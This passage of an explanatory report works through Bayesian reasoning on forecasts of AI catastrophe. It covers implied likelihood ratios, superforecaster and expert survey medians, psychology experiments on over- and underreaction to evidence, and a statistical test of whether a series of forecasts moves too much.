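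There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to measure whether forecasters underestimate AI risk. Robins points out that superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which one did. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in 43 events given that chance should happen, so that result alone proves little. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also found that AI benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Errors in the same direction on several AI questions are a better reason to suspect that forecasters underestimate AI risk too, although forecasting a test score is a different task from forecasting a catastrophe.

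Superforecasters' general record doesn't obviously justify preferring them to specialists either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Robins notes that AI specialists give higher estimates of the risk, so pooling with them would have left his forecast higher.

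He needs to know what information the superforecasters have, as well as how accurate they are. If they are well calibrated and know everything he knows, he should adopt their 0.88%, which implies evidence of 82 to 1 against his view. If they have no information that he lacks, their forecast gives him no new facts about AI, but it may still be a sign that he has reasoned badly.

If they are well calibrated and their evidence is entirely separate from his, he should multiply his odds by *their* implied likelihood ratio, which he can calculate only if he knows their prior. The table assumes that they and Robins started from the same prior, and that the two bodies of evidence are independent both if the catastrophe happens and if it doesn't (own arithmetic).

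| Shared prior | Ratio implied by the superforecasters' 0.88% | Robins's new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9 for | 87% |
| 0.88% | 1 | 42% |
| 5% | 5.9 against | 11% |
| 20% | 28 against | 2.5% |

In the first row, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.88% should more than double Robins's 42% probability of doom. They began at 0.1%, so whatever they learned made them more worried, and he hadn't yet taken it into account. Averaging the two forecasts couldn't produce that result, because an average always lies between them. In practice, Robins and the superforecasters have read many of the same arguments, so multiplying his odds by their whole ratio would count those arguments twice.

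How the forecasters were chosen also matters. In 2025, Robins used a figure of 0.12%, which he took to be typical of superforecasters. It comes from a study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A commenter on Robins's post pointed out that the study had deliberately sought out sceptics. A group of sceptics will give a low number whether or not AI is dangerous, so the number has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

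Shapira gave the opposite example of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%. Giving that figure a 60% weight would lower Robins's 42.22% only to 36% (own arithmetic).

Robins's third factor was the closest to a real likelihood ratio. He argued that AI developers were more likely to believe their work was safe if it was safe than if it was dangerous, and he gave their lack of alarm a factor of 0.6. By 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow development because of the danger of losing control. Robins then dropped the factor because he had decided that developers may ignore risks or accept them.

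But if developers' silence is evidence against danger, their raising the alarm must be evidence for it. Suppose they would stay silent 90% of the time if AI were safe and 54% of the time if it were dangerous, which gives the ratio of 0.6. They would then raise the alarm 10% of the time if AI were safe and 46% of the time if it were dangerous, so an alarm would favor danger by 4.6 to 1 (own figures). Dropping the factor is consistent only if Robins now thinks developers would be about equally likely to speak up whether AI was safe or dangerous.

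### Medians of a group

Survey reports usually give a group's median forecast. Dividing the odds of the new median by the odds of the old one gives a ratio that may not match the change in any one participant's odds. In the example below, three invented people each answer the same question twice.

| Respondent | First forecast | Second forecast | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 10% | 11 for |
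| Ben | 5% | 4% | 1.3 against |
| Cara | 40% | 30% | 1.6 against |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 2.1 for |

The median doubled even though two of the three people became less worried. The median was Ben's forecast in the first survey and Ana's in the second, so the ratio of 2.1 compares Ben's prior with Ana's posterior.

Real surveys can also show a group's overall forecast changing while most members barely change their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares two rounds of questions about how important AI will be. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, but the answer that the largest number of superforecasters considered most likely changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

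Medians for different scenarios have the same problem. In the institute's 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast was a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The odds differ by a factor of 5.4 (own arithmetic), but the two medians may have come from different people, so perhaps no expert thinks that rapid progress multiplies the odds by 5.4.

The solution is to calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median of the ratios. The Forecasting Research Institute did this to estimate how much of the total risk of a global catastrophe experts attributed to AI. It divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk, and the median share was 67% if AI progress is rapid. Dividing the median AI risk (10%) by the median total risk (15%) happens to give the same answer. But for Ana, Ben and Cara, the median of the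 individual ratios is 1.3 to 1 against, whereas the ratio of the medians is 2.1 to 1 in favour.

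## How closely real updates follow the evidence

The implied ratio recovers the weight a person gave to some evidence, which may not be the weight the evidence deserved. Nobody knows the correct ratio for most arguments about AI. But psychologists can set problems in which the correct ratio can be calculated by counting poker chips, and people's answers are wrong in fairly regular ways.

### Bags of poker chips

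In the 1960s the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards asked people to guess which of two bags some poker chips came from. In a typical version, one bag was 70% red and 30% blue, and the other was the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random, so the prior was 50%, and drew chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Participants then gave the probability that this was the mostly red bag.

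In an example that Edwards published in 1968, the draw is 8 red chips and 4 blue ones. Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as probable, so the likelihood ratio is:

(7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ = 29.6

The probability of the mostly red bag should therefore rise from 50% to 97%. Most people answer between 70% and 80%, which implies a likelihood ratio between 2.3 and 4. The chips provide 4.9 bits of evidence, but people respond as if they provided between 1.2 and 2. Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

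Only the surplus of red chips over blue affects the ratio. Four red chips and no blue ones would also give 29.6, as would 104 red and 100 blue, though the latter draw looks almost uninformative.

Later experiments mostly agreed with Edwards. Daniel Benjamin, the economist who led *Redefine statistical significance*, reviewed this research in 2019 and concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". His appendix lists more than 500 experimental conditions, from 21 papers, in which participants saw signals of this symmetric kind. But each individual signal was at least as strong as a chip from a bag that is 60% red, which has a ratio of 1.5.

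### Weak evidence counts for too much

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how people update on evidence of 16 different strengths, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to about 20. They told 500 people that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. The share of diamonds in one deck equalled the share of spades in the other. Participants saw the suit of one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck.

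People overreacted to the weakest cards, treating them as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to the strong ones. The change came where a card should have moved them from 50% to 64%, a ratio of about 1.8. If strength means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this curve fits the average answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The next table converts the curve back into probabilities and ratios (own arithmetic).

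| True ratio | Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 1.05 |
| 1.22 | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 72% | 2.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 83% | 5 |
| 20 | 95% | 88% | 7.6 |

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely and therefore pull their estimate towards a typical strength. Participants who had more practice or did better on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions. When the two decks had the same proportions, so that a card carried no information, 96% of answers were exactly 50%.

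The curve would give an implied ratio of about 9 for a single card as strong as Edwards's 12 chips, although that is slightly beyond the range tested. His participants' answers implied a ratio of only between 2.3 and 4. The comparison is loose because the two experiments had different participants, but it fits another result from the card experiment, in which participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards.

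News about AI often arrives in small pieces. Suppose a forecaster reads 20 independent reports, each with a true ratio of 1.02. Together they should multiply the odds by 1.5. If the forecaster updates after each report and follows the curve every time, the odds are multiplied by about 2.5. A single summary with the same total strength would multiply them by only about 1.55 (own arithmetic). Two people could therefore receive the same evidence and have different implied ratios because one follows the news more closely.

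Readers can't reliably use the table to correct a real forecast, for example by treating an implied ratio of 5 as evidence with a ratio of 9. The participants knew the exact contents of both decks, but a forecaster has to guess the likelihoods and may get them wrong in either direction. The curve is also an average over people who differed a good deal.

### Neglecting the prior

In the experiments with a prior of 50%, any error in the final odds had to come from the treatment of the evidence. With other priors, people can also give the prior too little weight, an error known as base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, study people who make either error. One standard way to write this is:

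log(posterior odds) = α × log(prior odds) + β × log(likelihood ratio)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has α and β equal to 1. A β below 1 means underreaction to the evidence, and an α below 1 means base-rate neglect. Subtracting the logarithm of the prior odds from both sides gives the ratio that a reader would recover:

implied ratio = (prior odds)^(α − 1) × (likelihood ratio)^β

Suppose α is 0.8 and the evidence is irrelevant, with a true ratio of 1. A person who starts at 50% stays there, but one who starts at 1% ends at about 2.5%, which implies a ratio of 2.5. With MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million, the same slight underweighting of the prior produces a ratio of about 40 (own figures and arithmetic). A large implied ratio from a tiny prior may therefore show only that the person did not fully account for the prior.

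### Forecasters who published twice

A forecast published a few years ago is a better prior than a base rate chosen afterwards, because the forecaster held it at the time. Ajeya Cotra published probabilities for transformative AI in 2020 and again in 2022. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled that estimate soon afterwards. Neither forecaster should be held to these old numbers.

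| Forecast | Earlier | Later | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Carlsmith, catastrophe by 2070 | 5% | over 10% | over 2.1 |

Cotra described her update in this way, as likelihood ratios of about 3 and 1.5. The first ratio, for 2036, rises slightly once the two years that passed without transformative AI are removed from the prior. If those years had accounted for 1 of the original 15 percentage points, it would be 3.3 (own arithmetic). But Cotra changed her forecast partly because she now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI in mind, so part of the ratio comes from a change in the event being forecast rather than from evidence.

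Carlsmith's ratio is even harder to read as evidence. In 2021 he also gave a 65% chance that somebody would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070, so his 5% forecast implied a risk of about 7.7% if such systems were built. Becoming certain that they were coming would have raised his overall forecast only to that 7.7%, a ratio of 1.6. To get past 10%, he also had to raise his estimate of how dangerous they would be (own arithmetic).

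He did so mainly by thinking about the 7.7%. It meant he expected to be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine, even after seeing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He realized he would be much more worried than that. He allows that he may also have received worrying evidence in the meantime, but his preferred explanation is that the 5% was a mistake. If so, much of the ratio of 2.1 comes from correcting an error in his prior.

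### Superforecasters from 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly asked superforecasters about AI risk, but it is hard to measure their updates because it is hard to find two answers to the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. In the 2026 survey, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity, was 2.4%. These figures give an odds ratio of 6.4, but such a catastrophe is more likely than extinction.

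The tournament also included questions about catastrophes of that size. Using the answers to those questions removes most of the apparent update. The last column shows this report's own arithmetic.

| AI catastrophe by | 2022 tournament | 2026 survey | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 1.2 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 1.1 |

For 2030, the ratio of 10 comes from a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point. This ratio may be too low, because about half of the period had passed without a catastrophe by the second survey. If the risk were the same in each year, the prior for the remaining years would be about 0.005% and the ratio about 20. For 2100, the superforecasters as a group appear to have learned almost nothing that bears on the risk.

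The table compares group medians, which can change when a panel's members change, even if no forecaster changes their mind. The two panels may not have had the same members. In a made-up example, a panel of five gives 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. If the two lowest forecasters leave and their replacements say 4% and 6%, the median rises from 2% to 4%, which implies a ratio of about 2. A ratio of 1.1 could easily come from turnover, and turnover could just as easily hide a larger change of mind. Superforecasters' estimates in 2026 were also higher than in earlier waves of the same survey, which is better evidence that forecasters changed their minds, provided that the same people answered each time.

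AI progressed faster between the two surveys than the superforecasters had expected. For example, AI won the Olympiad gold, to which they had given a 2.3% chance. Is a ratio near 1 for catastrophe by 2100 reasonable after such large errors?

The more surprising a result is, the more it can change a forecast. Evidence E multiplies the probability of a claim H by its relative belief ratio, P(E | H) / P(E), which is at most 1/P(E). A forecaster who had given Olympiad gold a 50% chance could at most have doubled their estimate of the risk. One who had given it a 2.3% chance could in principle have multiplied their estimate by 43. The superforecasters' surprise would have allowed a very large update but did not require one, because a surprising result can still be irrelevant to the claim. If Olympiad gold accounted for the whole change in the last row of the table, they must have thought gold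 had a 2.6% chance if a catastrophe was coming by 2100 and a 2.3% chance otherwise (own arithmetic).

This would be sensible for someone who already expected dangerously capable AI well before 2100. A gold medal in 2025 suggests that such AI will come sooner, but the forecast for 2100 can rise only a little. The next table shows the most that faster progress alone could add to a risk of 2.13% if only such AI could cause the catastrophe. In each row, the forecaster becomes certain that such AI will arrive by 2100 but learns nothing about how dangerous it would be (own figures and arithmetic).

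| Earlier probability of dangerously capable AI by 2100 | Highest risk after the update | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4.3% | 2 |
| 25% | 8.5% | 4.3 |

Someone in the top row who moved from 2.13% to 2.4% would have updated as far as the evidence about capabilities allowed. Cotra's model, run with superforecasters' inputs, had a median of about 2090, which is closer to the middle row, but the superforecasters did not necessarily believe its output. Good news about safety could also have cancelled part of the increase.

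A harder question is whether the superforecasters' way of thinking about AI was wrong. A forecaster in 2022 might have seen a 10% chance that their whole approach to AI was badly mistaken. If it was, the chance of a gold medal was 20% and the risk of catastrophe was 10%; if not, they were about 0.3% and 1.3%. The weighted averages match the tournament's forecasts of 2.3% for gold and 2.13% for catastrophe. After the gold medal, the chance that the approach was mistaken rises from 10% to 87%, and the risk of catastrophe rises to almost 9%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (own figures and arithmetic).

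A forecaster could avoid this conclusion by arguing that the mistake was specific to mathematics competitions. That argument gets weaker with each further underestimate of AI progress, unless the errors all have the same harmless cause. A ratio near 1 for 2100 is therefore defensible only if the forecaster can explain why errors about what AI can do should not change their view of its dangers.

### Updates that people could have made in advance

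Carlsmith noticed that many people became more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, although they had expected AI to improve. He argued that anyone who can foresee such a reaction should allow for it now, and used GPT-6, then years away, as an example.

Suppose that someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their forecast today should be:

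0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The mistake he has in mind is answering without imagining how the event would feel. The person says that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their forecast of catastrophe to only 20%, which makes today's forecast 18%, but when the system appears they are alarmed and jump to 50%. Someone could exploit the inconsistency. At 18%, the person should be willing to agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them then, but they end up valuing it at $50.

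Moving from 18% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4.6 (own arithmetic). But the person had given an 80% probability to GPT-6 being this good, so learning that it was could raise their forecast by a factor of at most 1.25, to 22.5%. The rest of the change has to come from something more surprising than GPT-6's capability, or from a prior that failed to reflect what the person would think.

The average of a person's possible future forecasts, weighted by how probable each one is, must equal their present forecast. They should therefore see at most a 1 in x chance that their probability for a claim will grow x-fold, because if the chance were higher, those cases alone would bring the average above the present forecast. Someone at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. A person who agreed with the tournament's 0.01% for a catastrophe by 2030 should have seen at most a 10% chance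 of rising to 0.1%, where the median stood four years later. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. At 99.99%, they should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

The direction of an update can be predictable, contrary to a common misreading. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and that their risk will rise to 10%. The 20% chance that a sign will reduce the risk to zero balances this predictable increase.

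A person who thinks AGI will probably arrive but will probably be safe is in the same position. They can expect to become only slightly more worried as AGI gets closer. Moving from 8% to 10% implies a likelihood ratio of 1.3 (own arithmetic). A passenger who sees no sign would need further evidence that the waterfall is big to justify jumping to 50%.

Carlsmith mostly trusts his future reactions enough to adopt them today, because his future self will know more, but he makes an exception for known biases. People who are afraid of flying can predict that they will consider a crash more likely once they are on the plane, and this is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. The card experiment gives some grounds for caution about future reactions to AI. A vivid demonstration of a new AI system may be weak evidence that people overweight, in which case the right response is to discount the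 later reaction and leave the earlier forecast alone.

Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number just to stay consistent. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk from AI at about 0.00002%. By the 1 in x rule, he should have thought there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that his estimate would ever reach 20%. If he later found 20% reasonable, Carlsmith would advise him to say "oops" and adopt it, because the earlier figure may have been much too low.

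People are especially likely to be careless when they state very small probabilities. In an imagined dialogue, someone has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say 1 in 10⁵⁰, then change it to 1 in 10⁴⁰ when challenged. The change implies a ratio of ten billion, or 33 bits of evidence, although the speaker has learned nothing new.

### How much a series of forecasts should move

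Forecasters who often change their minds are either learning a lot or reacting to noise. Augenblick and Rabin distinguish these cases by measuring two quantities in a series of probabilities for one event, without needing to know what evidence the forecaster saw.

*Movement* is the sum of the squared changes. Going from 25% to 50% and then to 0% gives 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16.

*Uncertainty* is p × (1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The same series begins with an uncertainty of 3/16 and ends at zero.

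If a forecaster updates correctly, their expected movement equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty. For example, a forecaster predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, they go to 0% and stay there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, they go to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. In the second case, the forecaster moves more than their uncertainty falls, even though they update correctly.

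The proof needs only one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from a to b, then movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b)

A correct forecaster's b equals a on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. If its average over many forecasts is positive, the person tends to drift back towards 50%, as people do when they overreact to news or neglect what they already knew. A negative average suggests underreaction or confirmation bias (in this model, giving too much weight to one's earlier belief).

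Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question also tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be a fairly stable trait.

Augenblick and colleagues used the same method to look for the pattern from the card experiment in betting and financial markets, where the stakes are much higher. They analyzed more than 5 million transactions on sporting events and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. News is usually weak evidence about an outcome that is months away and much stronger evidence about one that is days away. In both markets, prices moved too much while the outcome was distant and too little as it approached. For the share index, the excess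 movement disappeared or reversed about two weeks before the options expired. This research would predict that forecasters overreact to each piece of news when they make AI forecasts for 2050 or 2100, although a market price is not the belief of any one person.

A forecaster can make this error and still have a good track record. For example, a forecaster who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest signal suggests may still be well calibrated, with events given an 80% chance happening 80% of the time. But the forecasts would swing back and forth without ever becoming more certain, and the movement test would detect this.

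### Why a single pair of forecasts is not enough

With one prior, a, and one posterior, b, the test reduces to (2a − 1)(a − b). Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% gives +0.045, and a move to 0% would have given −0.045. Any move towards 50% looks like overreaction and any move away from it looks like underreaction, however good the evidence was. In theory, the scores should only average zero over everything that could have happened, and a single pair shows just one of those possibilities. A forecaster who starts at exactly 50% always scores zero, even after an absurd update.

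A long series of forecasts from one person can sometimes be enough to suggest that they move too much. A correct forecaster who starts at 10% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well and on others he finds the argument for catastrophe oddly specific. If someone's forecast swung between 10% and 50% from day to day, each swing would add 0.4² = 0.16, and the total would pass 1.64 on the eleventh swing (this report's own figures). Carlsmith mentions a possible explanation from Grace, that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once and different parts come to mind on different days.

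No similar test can show that a single forecaster moved too little. Someone who correctly expects a rare but decisive event may make only tiny updates for years because the event hasn't happened. The superforecasters' steady forecasts about 2100 are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of stubbornness.

Combining many forecasters would help, but Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. By my calculation, small probabilities reach that total very slowly.

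| Revision | Movement | Revisions needed for a total of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.13% to 2.4% | 0.000007 | about 410,000 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 15% to 35% | 0.04 | 75 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | 34 |

Researchers could realistically collect enough revisions on questions about AI benchmarks, where probabilities often change by tens of percentage points, but it would be much harder to collect enough on questions about extinction.

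This test doesn't work for forecasters who revise only an expected date, because a date has no limits like 0% and 100% against which to judge whether a change is large. They would also need to report their uncertainty each time.

Even with plenty of data, the test detects bad updating far better than bad priors. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who processed every signal correctly but started at 60% instead of the correct 50%. With 100 series of forecasts, the test rejected them only 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.
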